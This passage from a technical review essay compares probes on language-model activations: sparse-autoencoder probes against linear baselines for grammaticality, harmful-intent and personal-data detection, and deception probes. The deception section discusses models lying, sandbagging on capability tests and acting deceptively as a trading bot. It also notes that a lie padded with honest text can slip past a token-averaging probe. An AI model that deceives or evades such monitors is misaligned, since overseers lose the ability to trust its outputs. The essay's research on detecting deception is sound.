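A fairer comparison would first weaken logistic regression, with a stronger penalty or fewer training sentences, until it agrees with the original labels as often as the latent does. Subtracting the two equations above gives

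$$A_{\text{corr}} = A_{\text{orig}} + m\,(1-2u).$$

If $A_{\text{orig}}$ were equal for both classifiers, the one that did better on the overturned sentences would also have higher overall accuracy on the corrected labels, because losses on other sentences could not cancel its lead. If the latent still led, its advantage could not come merely from fitting the original labels less well. There would be no reason to think the latent represents grammaticality better than logistic regression does if the weakened logistic regression caught up.

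The thresholds also need to be set so that all three classifiers reject the same share of sentences. The judges probably overturned "grammatical" more often than "ungrammatical", because most of the labels are "grammatical" and the judges were told to reject any sentence with a fault. Without matched thresholds, a classifier that calls more sentences ungrammatical would then do better on the sentences whose labels were overturned, whatever it detects.

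### Language models as judges of grammar

Both controls still depend on the majority vote being correct. The forum post describes the same kind of check and gives the prompt, which asked about "grammatical correctness and proper punctuation" and required a sentence to have no faults in either. Subhash and Josh considered a missing full stop a basic mistake, and they added the punctuation requirement because the models otherwise accepted sentences without one. They acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the prompt. But CoLA's labels concern morphology, syntax and meaning, so a missing full stop is not a reason to change a label.

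Faulty punctuation could favour the latent directly. Three of its five sentences have faulty final punctuation. For example, "He will can go" has no full stop, and "I don't remember what all I said?" ends a statement with a question mark. All five of logistic regression's sentences end correctly. The classifiers use only the activation at the last token, where a missing full stop would be conspicuous, so the latent may partly detect bad punctuation and agree with the judges for that reason. Five sentences are far too few to establish this. Correcting the punctuation of all 1,000 sentences and rerunning the judges and classifiers would test it.

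Punctuation can't explain why the judges also rejected the Gilgamesh sentence, which ends properly. Language models learn from broadly similar text, so the judges and Gemma may both tend to treat rare constructions as errors. When they make the same mistake, the comparison counts it as a success for the latent.

The judges also seem to have overturned too many labels. If the students had disputed labels at the same 13% rate across the 1,000 sentences, they would have disputed 130, and so upheld at least 120 of the 250 that the language models overturned. This estimate is rough, because 13% of 200 is only 26 sentences. Those 26 labels are also not all wrong. Warstadt and colleagues attribute two of the 13 percentage points to errors in the source files and the other eleven to missing context or differences of dialect.

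People without linguistic training may disagree with linguists more often. For *JCoLA* (2023), a Japanese counterpart to CoLA, crowd workers judged 200 sentences from the main part of the dataset, and the majority judgement differed from the label for 20.5% of them. The languages differ, but this figure is close enough to 25% that the language models may be judging sentences roughly as an ordinary reader would. In a dataset of linguists' judgements, a label that an ordinary reader would reject is not necessarily a mistake.

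Subhash and Josh wrote that they lacked the resources to rate 1,000 sentences themselves. It would be enough for native speakers to judge the 250 overturned sentences, mixed with a similar number of others, without seeing either label.

### Label errors in common test sets

CoLA's labels depend unusually heavily on the judge, but wrong labels are common in test sets. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. They used a classifier's predicted probabilities to flag probably mislabelled examples, then showed each one to five crowd workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers supported it. On average, the workers confirmed about half of the flagged errors.

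The average error rate was at least 3.3%. Rates for individual datasets ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw's sketches, and the rate for IMDB's film reviews was 2.9%. These are lower bounds, since nobody checked the examples the classifier did not flag.

Northcutt and colleagues tested whether wrong labels affect the ranking of models on two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Correcting or removing the wrong labels did not change the ranking on either benchmark, but the ranking did change on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, larger networks agreed with the original labels more often than smaller networks did, and with the corrected labels less often. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the small network ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%.

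Northcutt and colleagues note that this is not overfitting in the usual sense, because the larger networks generalise better to the faulty labels of new images. Logistic regression on CoLA fits the same description. But the ImageNet result is stronger evidence about the smaller models, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. If a model does not predict the original label "tiger", there are 999 other possible labels, so it will seldom match the corrected one by chance. CoLA has only two classes, so any prediction that differs from the original label automatically matches the corrected one.

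### The full stop at the end

The second dataset contains texts by people and by ChatGPT-3.5, and the task is to tell which is which. Latent 105150 has an AUC of 0.82 on it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the latent was active mostly on full stops and other punctuation, although its automatic interpretation is "statistical or numerical data and measurements". They then counted the last tokens in the dataset and found that AI texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts more often ended in a space.

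This is a shortcut, a feature of the dataset that predicts the label but has little to do with the property of interest. A probe that relies on it would fail if someone deleted a full stop. The shortcut is especially easy to use here because the probes use only the last token.

A rough calculation shows how large the shortcut could be. If a latent is simply on for texts that end in a full stop and off for the rest, its AUC is

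$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_{\text{AI}} - p_{\text{human}}),$$

where the two $p$'s are the shares of AI and human texts that end that way. An AUC of 0.82 would require a gap of 64 percentage points, for example 90% against 26%. Logistic regression has an AUC of 0.975 on this dataset, which would take a gap of 95 points, so it probably uses other information as well. That could be real differences in style, or it could be more shortcuts. To find out, one could strip the final punctuation and spaces from every text and train the probes again, or test the existing probes only on the exceptions, meaning AI texts without a final full stop and human texts with one.

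Logistic regression revealed the same shortcut. Kantamneni and colleagues applied the trained probe to 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and ranked the tokens by their average score. The highest-ranked tokens were mostly punctuation, such as a full stop followed by a closing quotation mark.

Other datasets in the collection have similar problems. A single latent that supposedly represents mathematical or programming notation has an AUC of at least 0.988 on each of three tasks about different categories of news. It can hardly represent all three topics, and Kantamneni and colleagues attribute its success to the length of the texts. On two of these tasks, nearly every method they tried has an AUC that rounds to 1.000. Such results raise every method's average but don't show that any of them can recognise a news topic.

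An odd description doesn't always indicate a shortcut. The best latent for recognising places in Italy has an AUC of 0.989, but its description is "names of researchers and scientific authors". Kantamneni and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the description, because the latent's score suggests that it does respond to Italian concepts.

### Whether the SAE was necessary

The paper concludes that ordinary baselines can find both kinds of fault. This is convincing for wrong labels. Sorting sentences by how confidently a classifier contradicts their labels is simple and needs no SAE, and on CoLA it produced a list at least as good as the latent's. The method of Northcutt and colleagues is a refined version of this procedure.

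The case is weaker for the punctuation shortcut. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh recall that they first thought only SAE probes could reveal it. At their co-author Neel Nanda's suggestion, they ran logistic regression on the Pile as a sanity check and were surprised that it worked. By then they knew what to look for, and someone who didn't might have dismissed a list of punctuation marks as noise. The check therefore shows that the baseline contains the evidence, but not that a researcher would have noticed it.

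Subhash and Josh also found the work "considerably easier" with SAEs, largely because the website Neuronpedia already displays the latents of public SAEs with descriptions and example texts. That advantage comes partly from the website, and someone could build a similar one for probes. They also argue that the method itself helps. Logistic regression combines everything it uses into one score, so its top tokens may show only the strongest shortcut, whereas an SAE probe lists several latents that one can inspect separately. If AI texts in some dataset differed from human ones in both length and final punctuation, the punctuation difference might never reach the top of the baseline's list.

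A table of last tokens and text lengths for each class would have exposed these particular shortcuts without any model, but only if someone had thought to make one. Subhash and Josh suspect that SAEs might do better than baselines on a benchmark that required a lot of this kind of investigation in a short time. One could test this by planting known faults in clean datasets, giving some researchers SAEs and others only logistic regression, and counting the faults and false alarms each group reports in an hour.

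## Harmful requests and personal data: opposite verdicts under distribution shift

Developers often have to train a detector on one kind of text and use it on another. For example, users keep inventing new ways to disguise harmful requests, and privacy rules can keep real messages out of the training data. In the study of 113 datasets, only eight tasks tested such shifts, and logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes on them. In 2025, two other groups each studied a single task in more depth and reached opposite conclusions.

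### Harmful intent in user prompts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had expected SAE probes to work better than raw-activation probes on unfamiliar prompts (*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*). They thought a probe limited to a few latents would have to rely on the main concepts behind harmful intent, while a probe on the raw activation could also use many faint cues that predict the label only in the training data.

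A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model would refuse. Some harmful prompts contained a jailbreak, which is wording meant to trick the model into complying. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request inside an innocent task, such as counting its words, so a probe that only detects alarming vocabulary would misjudge them. The training prompts and the unfamiliar test prompts differed in four ways:

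| | Training | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Harmless prompts | Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | Chat data, and prompts that only sound toxic |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role-play and a computer-generated suffix | Two others |
| Innocent tasks | Count the words, or ignore one item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals, or list synonyms |

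The experiment used 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. The probes used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Max-pooling worked best, but using only the marker that closes the user's turn worked about as well.

The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe with a single latent could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Two ways of choosing the latents gave similar results.

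The linear probe was almost perfect, so the SAE probe could at best have tied with it, and nearly every disagreement between them must be an error by the SAE probe. A single AUC can't show whether those errors come from the new jailbreaks, the innocent tasks or the prompts that only sound toxic. Separate scores for each group would narrow this down.

Inspecting latents did expose a fault in an early version of the data. One latent seemed to respond to question marks, and it was among the best at separating HarmBench from Alpaca because only Alpaca contained questions. The two datasets also differed in details such as whether examples ended in brackets. Before the final experiments, Smith and colleagues removed the formatting differences they had found. They doubt they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, unless they had read the data by hand. The cleaning probably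 improved the linear probe's score too, since the probe could otherwise have learned the same shortcuts.

### Probes on the reconstruction

An SAE probe may do badly because it uses too few latents, or because the SAE failed to encode the relevant information in the first place. To find out which, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction $\hat h$ instead of the activation $h$. This probe draws on every active latent, so a limit on the number of latents can't explain its errors. Its performance fell short of the ordinary probe's by these amounts:

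| SAE | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUC, the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.95 on unfamiliar prompts. Given a harmful and a harmless prompt, it would score the harmless one as more harmful about one time in twenty, compared with about one in a thousand for the ordinary probe.

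Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards relevant information. This is the most likely explanation, but the reconstructions could also retain the information while the probe learns a direction that works only on prompts similar to its training prompts. One could test this by training a new probe on reconstructions of some of the unfamiliar prompts and testing it on the rest. A score close to 1 would mean that the reconstructions retain the information.

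The team also suspected the SAEs' training data. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any conversations, so they might lack latents for concepts specific to chat. Training new SAEs on chat data helped about as much as continuing to train the old ones on it. The continued training closed about half the gap between the SAE probes and the linear probe.

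However, the reconstruction probe's deficit shrank by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039, while the best single latent improved considerably. The further training therefore seems to have helped mainly by concentrating harmful intent in fewer latents. Even adding the probes' own training prompts to the SAE's data made no significant difference.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help a sparse probe. The SAE may also have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, or it may represent misleading cues just as well as real ones. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. After this and several other negative results, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

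### Personal data in messages to Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) compares several detectors for this. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it had a commercial interest in SAEs doing well, although it also reports results that don't favour them.

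The probes run on Llama 3.1 8B, which processes each message alongside the main model. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 12, using general web text in English and Japanese. The probes classify every token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none. All the training examples were synthetic to protect real users. The three test sets were more synthetic text, a mixture that also included synthetic text formatted like real messages, and real messages to Rakuten's agents.

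The main measure was recall, the share of personal data items that a method finds, because missing an item is worse than a false alarm. An exact match required the right first and last tokens. A partial match required the method to flag at least half of an item's tokens as personal data of any kind.

The SAE probe was considerably more robust than the probes on raw activations when the test data changed from synthetic to real. It also did better than attention probes, which can combine information from several tokens, even after Goodfire tuned them extensively. DeBERTa, a smaller language model that Goodfire trained directly for the task, equalled the SAE probe on exact matches and beat it on partial ones. Goodfire still argues for probes because adding a new one takes few extra resources and doesn't change the existing ones.

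The SAE probe detected personal data with an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same Llama model. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. The probe was also 10 to 500 times cheaper than larger language models with similar accuracy. These results support probes in general, not specifically SAE probes, because a probe on raw activations costs about as little.

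Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's production data when it built the probes, and it reports overall scores instead of individual errors. It describes the latents behind the SAE probe as very interpretable but leaves those results for later work. Goodfire therefore provides no counterpart to the question-mark latent and no list of messages that only the SAE probe classified correctly.

### Differences that could explain the results

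The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | DeepMind | Goodfire and Rakuten |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | One per prompt | One per token |
| Pooling | Max-pooling, or one fixed token | None, except in the attention probes |
| Label noise | None added | None added in the main test, 1% to 50% in a separate one |
| Language | English | English and Japanese |
| SAE training data | Ordinary text, then chat data | English and Japanese web text |
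| Inputs to the SAE probe | 1 to 50 latents | All latents |
| Classifier on raw activations | Linear probe | XGBoost, random forest or attention probe |
| Shift | New sources, jailbreaks and innocent tasks | Synthetic to real messages |

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. The SAE probe's lead at Rakuten must therefore come from how easily a classifier learned a rule that also worked on real messages, so the choice of classifier matters. XGBoost and random forests consist of decision trees, which compare one input with a threshold at each branch. This suits latents better than raw activations, because a single branch can check whether a latent for phone numbers is active, while a tree needs many branches to approximate a direction in the raw activations that logistic regression learns directly.

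Goodfire tried logistic regression but reports only the classifier that worked best for each kind of input. If it chose these classifiers using synthetic data, others may have worked better on real messages. Tree-based classifiers probably don't fully explain the difference, because the attention probe on raw activations learns directions and still did worse than the SAE probe. But the results don't include the plain linear probe that did so well in DeepMind's study.

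Goodfire's SAE probe could also use every latent, which helps if many latents each capture a small part of a concept. But DeepMind's reconstruction probe used all the latents too and still did worse on unfamiliar prompts.

The language of the text may have affected the results. On data like the training data, Goodfire's SAE probes did better than its activation probes for Japanese and mixed text but not for English alone. This fits the negative results on English text in other studies. However, the three comparisons used different SAEs, and the Japanese one also used a different version of Llama. Separate scores for the English and Japanese messages from real users would be more informative.

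Added label noise can't explain the main result, because Goodfire introduced it only in a separate experiment. In that experiment, SAE probes generally did better than activation probes, including on English. The noise was fairly mild, since it only replaced the label for one kind of personal data with the label for another. A phone number might be labeled "address", but it was never labeled harmless.

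Pooling is also an unlikely explanation, because it made little difference in DeepMind's study. Token-level labels are more plausible. A phone number is recognisable from a few neighbouring tokens, so one or two latents may be enough to detect it, whereas harmful intent can depend on the whole prompt. Neither study tested this explanation.

Goodfire suggests that its smaller dictionary helped. The dictionary has eight latents per activation coordinate, compared with 32 in most earlier work, and a larger one may split a concept into narrow latents that generalise badly. But dictionary size made little difference in the study of 113 datasets, which included an SAE with fewer than five latents per coordinate.

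Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that explaining another disagreement about SAE classifiers would require matching the model, data, latent selection and classifier. Explaining this disagreement would require the same. The most useful single addition would probably be logistic regression on raw activations, tested on Rakuten's real messages.

### Errors shared across SAE sizes

If an SAE discards information about harmful intent, a larger dictionary may not recover it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) gives a reason for doubt. It compares SAEs of different sizes token by token on text from the Pile. The SAEs were for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layer DeepMind used in the chat version of the model, and each had about 60 active latents per token.

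For each pair of SAEs, they looked for the single number $c$ that best predicts the larger one's squared error from the smaller one's:

$$\lVert e_{\text{large}} \rVert_2^2 \approx c\,\lVert e_{\text{small}} \rVert_2^2 .$$

Suppose the smaller SAE has squared errors of 10, 4 and 1 on three tokens. If the larger SAE has errors of 6, 2.4 and 0.6, then $c=0.6$ predicts all three exactly, and the larger SAE's error is 40% lower on every token. If its errors are instead 1, 4 and 6, no value of $c$ works well. The prediction was generally accurate in the real data, though less so for SAEs further apart in size. Larger SAEs therefore mostly have their highest errors in the same contexts as smaller ones, even though their average error is lower.

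Some of this agreement may come from the length of the activations. A long vector can have a large error even when the SAE captures the usual share of it, so dividing each error by the activation's length would make the test stricter. The test also used general web text, so the result doesn't show that harmful prompts are among the difficult contexts. Measuring the reconstruction error on the prompts that DeepMind's SAE probes misjudged would help check this.

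Engels and colleagues also split the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't. In the middle layers, the second part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, if the number of active latents stayed the same. Replacing the encoder with an optimisation for each activation reduced the second part only slightly.

### One pass or an optimisation for each example

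That experiment bears on a suspected weakness of the SAE encoder, which computes every latent in a single pass, $z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})$.

Classical sparse coding has no encoder. It takes a dictionary $D$, the matrix whose columns are the directions $d_i$, and solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

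A standard algorithm for this, FISTA, usually starts with all latents at zero. At each step it adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks them all towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero. It typically takes 100 to 300 steps.

The two methods can give different answers when directions overlap. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ have length 1 and dot product 0.8, and let the activation be $d_1$. An encoder that takes the dot product of the activation with each direction gives the latents values of 1 and 0.8, so the second concept seems to be present. The optimisation with $\lambda = 0.1$ gives 0.9 and 0, because the first latent leaves too little of the activation unexplained to justify using the second. A trained encoder can learn weights and thresholds that avoid this mistake for combinations common in its training data, but they may not work for new combinations.

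Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study this difference between the methods in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They call it the amortisation gap because an SAE does most of the work of finding latents once, during training, and then reuses the encoder. They argue that linear probes also face a problem when a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. With a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once, linear methods need about 20,000 dimensions to recover the concepts, more than the few thousand that many language models have, while nonlinear methods such as FISTA need about 920.

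They tested this on artificial data whose true concepts they knew. Each concept has a random direction, and each activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the few active concepts. The task is to detect whether concept 1's strength exceeds 0.5. Concept 1 appears only with concepts from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with concepts from the second half in the test data. With three concepts, the training data might contain the pairs 1–2 and 2–3, and the test data 1–3. A classifier that learned to detect concept 1 partly through concept 2 would fail on the new pair.

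When FISTA had the true dictionary, a classifier on its output was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. The task is therefore solvable, but the true dictionary of a real language model is unknown. With 100 concepts and at least 1,000 training examples, sparse coding with a dictionary learned from the data reached 88%, the linear probe reached 68%, and all the SAEs did worse than the probe. Increasing the training examples from 100 to 100,000 did not close the gap. With thousands of concepts, however, dictionary learning became unreliable and sparse coding fell behind the linear probe.

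To test whether the encoder was the problem, Barin Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. With either the encoder or FISTA, the average correlation between the latents and their matched true concepts was about 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for sparse coding with its own dictionary. The SAEs therefore failed mainly because they had learned the wrong directions. One SAE design, TopK, learned good directions with 100 concepts, but not with 5,000.

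The paper's versions conflict on this point. According to the conference version's abstract, the encoder is the problem, and solving the optimisation for each example helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. According to the preprint's main text, the problem is the dictionary, though one of the preprint's appendices still describes consistent gains from replacing the encoder. The small improvement that Engels and colleagues found on Gemma fits the preprint's main text better.

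The artificial data also don't reproduce DeepMind's result. Linear probes did badly on new combinations of artificial concepts, but the linear probe for harmful intent was nearly perfect on unfamiliar prompts. Harmful intent may be easy to read linearly from Gemma's activations. A faulty dictionary could still explain why the SAE probes did worse. Nobody can check this by comparing the dictionary directly with the true concepts in Gemma, because those are unknown.

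### Whether probing tests the decomposition

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to DeepMind's interpretation of its results. He expects that sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones even with a perfect SAE, one that split every activation into understandable latents and left nothing out. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that hypothesis could be false however well SAEs decompose activations. For example, a perfect SAE might have hundreds of separate latents for kinds of fraud, weapons and disguises, and a probe with 20 latents would miss most of them.

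Neel Nanda, one of the study's authors, replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if they fail where linear probes succeed. He would have been satisfied if the SAEs had done slightly worse, but he took the size of the gap as a sign that they had not found the right concepts. He also said his pessimism about SAEs rested on several failed applications and on known flaws such as absorption, not on this experiment alone.

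Marks's objection is convincing for probes limited to a few latents, but it doesn't apply to the probe on the reconstruction, which used all of them and still had a deficit of 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts. Marks accepts that poor reconstruction is evidence against SAEs in particular. The reconstruction probe is therefore stronger evidence about the SAE itself, even though the sparse probes are closer to what someone might use.

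Marks would consider letting people choose which latents a probe may use a fair test of interpretability. He and his colleagues earlier removed latents related to gender from a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies, without needing examples labelled by gender. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words also works well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. In the study of 113 datasets, letting a language model choose the latents had mixed results.

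A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues proposed testing how well the methods predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, rather than the labels. An SAE might capture the model's own notion of harm, which could differ slightly from the notion behind the labels. Its latents would then predict the labels worse than a linear probe but might predict the behaviour better. DeepMind deliberately ignored refusals when labelling the data, so the experiment can't show whether this is the case.

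## Deception probes: what the errors have in common

Whether an answer is deceptive depends on the model as well as the text, because a false statement can also be a mistake, a joke or a line in a play. A request for help with a cyberattack, by contrast, is harmful however the model interprets it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. A probe that recognised it would be valuable, since a model that deceives well leaves little evidence in its text. But to train or test such a probe, researchers first have to decide which responses count as deceptive.

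### Apollo Research's probes

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published some of the best-known deception probes in 2025. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on activations from the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

One of their two training sets consists of instruction pairs. The model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, and the same statement follows both instructions, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal". The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement. Training excludes the statement's last five tokens, so the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true. The second training set consists of role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, such as an employee who wants a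 day off and claims to be ill. The probe's score for a response is the average of its scores for the individual tokens.

The test settings were meant to be more realistic. In one, the model plays a trading bot that can act on an insider tip and then has to answer its manager's questions about the trade. In another, it deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The probe's AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on the test sets. With a threshold that flagged 1% of chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

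The second result depends on which harmless texts set the threshold. Suppose that a probe's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary chat averages 0, honest replies in situations that invite a lie average 2, and deceptive replies average 4.5. The AUC between the two kinds of reply is then 0.96, but two ways of allowing 1% false positives give very different results:

| Texts that set the threshold | Threshold | Deceptive replies caught | Honest replies flagged in the same situations |
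|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 2.33 | 98.5% | 37% |
| Honest replies in the same situations | 4.33 | 57% | 1% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a probe can have a catch rate of 95 to 99% and still raise many false alarms on honest replies about sensitive matters. Ordinary chat is a sensible choice for a monitor used mostly on ordinary chat. The second row is more informative for someone investigating a model already under suspicion.

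### Honest responses that the probes flag

Apollo published its probe's scores for individual responses, so other researchers can look up the probe's mistakes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes two recurring faults. The probe sometimes fires on completely honest responses because it has learned a spurious correlation, and averaging over tokens can distort the score of a whole response.

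Averaging token scores mainly causes probes to miss lies. If a lie takes up five tokens that score 10 each and all other tokens score 0, the average is 5 in a ten-token reply but 0.5 in a 100-token reply. A model can therefore hide a lie from the probe by adding honest text around it.

Apollo acknowledges that its probes may respond to the topic of deception as well as to deception itself. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter et al., 2026) tests this with harmless prompts that lead to false or deceptive-sounding text. In one, the model plays an actor who has to recite the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week" in a rehearsal. In others, it completes a sentence sarcastically, plays a game in which only wrong answers are allowed, or translates somebody else's lie into Spanish. All of these responses are labelled "honest", so every alarm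 counts as a false positive.

Both of Apollo's probes flagged 87 to 100% of the responses in the tests of sarcasm, wrong answers, counterfactual statements and recital. They flagged fewer than 36% when the model paraphrased or translated a lie, or spoke as an alien who had just arrived on Earth. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes detect role-play, false information or text related to deception, and can't distinguish these from lies.

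The published examples suggest simpler reasons for some of the low rates. In the alien example, the model correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there is no falsehood to detect. In the paraphrase and translation examples, the model adds honest comments about its work, which lower the average score, while the recited line comes with no such comments. The Spanish text may also be unfamiliar to a probe trained on English. Scoring only the tokens of the lie would show whether the probes score a translated lie differently from a recited one.

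### Do the variants fail on the same responses?

The two probes shared most of their errors on sarcasm and recital, but not on a test in which the model spoke as a medieval peasant. On that test, the probe trained on role-playing flagged 96% of the responses and the probe trained on instruction pairs flagged 4%, so they disagreed on at least 92%. The role-playing probe had the higher false-positive rate on every test, so part of the difference may come from its threshold. But a difference in threshold alone is unlikely to produce such a large gap on one test and a small one on the others.

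Apollo also trained a probe on SAE latents, and it did somewhat worse than the probe on raw activations. To find out whether the two probes fail on the same responses, we would need to compare their errors response by response at matched thresholds.

Some of the errors may come from the instruction-pair method. The training labels record which instruction the model received, and an instruction can leave traces in the activations whatever the model then writes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this by inserting responses that make no claim about the fact in question. Probes could still separate the two instructions, so a high AUC on that task does not show that a probe detects lies. Probes may also respond to style. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found signs that probes trained on narrow pairs rely on hedging, shorter answers and changes of register. Training on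 more varied styles helped, which suggests that the activations also contain information more useful than these cues.

### Choosing the instructions

To measure how much the wording of the instructions matters, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, layers, sets of facts and rules for selecting tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the token selection rule. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

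These percentages depend on how widely each factor varies. The study had 57 instruction pairs, some of them controls about jokes or privacy, but only three layers on Gemma. Including very early layers, where the model has processed little of the text, would probably have increased the layer's share. Still, anyone building such a probe should spend more effort on the instructions than on the choice of facts.

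Sixteen of the pairs each targeted one type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or an overt lie. Natarajan and colleagues compared the probes from these pairs with the one from Apollo's default pair on ten test sets of Gemma's own responses. Several of the sets came from MASK, a benchmark that first elicits a model's belief in a neutral setting and then pressures the model to contradict it.

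| Test set | Default pair (AUC) | Best targeted pair (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The right-hand column is an upper bound, because the best of the sixteen probes was picked for each test set after the results were known. A single probe chosen on validation data had a mean of only 0.721. The largest gain is also inflated by a default probe that does worse than chance. Its AUC of 0.374 means that it usually ranks the honest response as more deceptive, and reversing its scores would give 0.626. The targeted probe improves on that by 0.07, although knowing to reverse the scores would have required labelled examples.

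Two further checks suggest that part of the gain is real. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a test set, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also had a model generate a test set for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the default on 12 of the 16 sets and ranked in the top three on eight sets, compared with about three sets expected by chance.

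Many of the targeted probes nevertheless score responses similarly. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies formed one group, with an average correlation of 0.85 between their scores, so combining them would probably correct few errors. The probe for counterfeit evidence formed a group of its own. Probes from different groups are better candidates for combining, but correlations over all responses don't show how much their errors overlap.

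In one example, the default probe flags a truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies correctly classifies it as honest. The prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive then asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the model answers truthfully. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may flag the truth when the role calls for a lie.

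They interpret their results as evidence that instruction pairs capture the intent to deceive. The Boeing response is hard to reconcile with that interpretation, since the model was instructed to protect the company and told the truth anyway. A probe that responds to the instruction, or to the conflict between the instruction and the answer, would make the same mistake. Testing honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt would help separate these possibilities, because the instruction would be constant.

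### Misleading statements that are true

Other probes are meant to detect falsehoods rather than deceptive intent. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested whether they also detect statements that mislead without being false. For example, a model asked what a hippopotamus eats can truthfully reply that most African predators hunt antelope and zebras, which wrongly implies that the hippopotamus is a predator.

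Berger wrote 97 questions with three possible answers each: honest, false, and misleading but not false. When asked to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 67 times. Mistral 7B managed only 22. Berger then trained probes on about 6,000 other statements labelled true or false, either alone or as the answer to a question, and applied them to all three answers in the same format:

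| Model | Training format | False answers flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Statement alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Statement alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |

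When the statements stood alone, the gap between false and misleading answers to the same question was significant for all three models by McNemar's test. With dialogue, it was significant only for Gemma. Berger takes this as a sign that probes trained on dialogue may detect deceptiveness as well as falsity.

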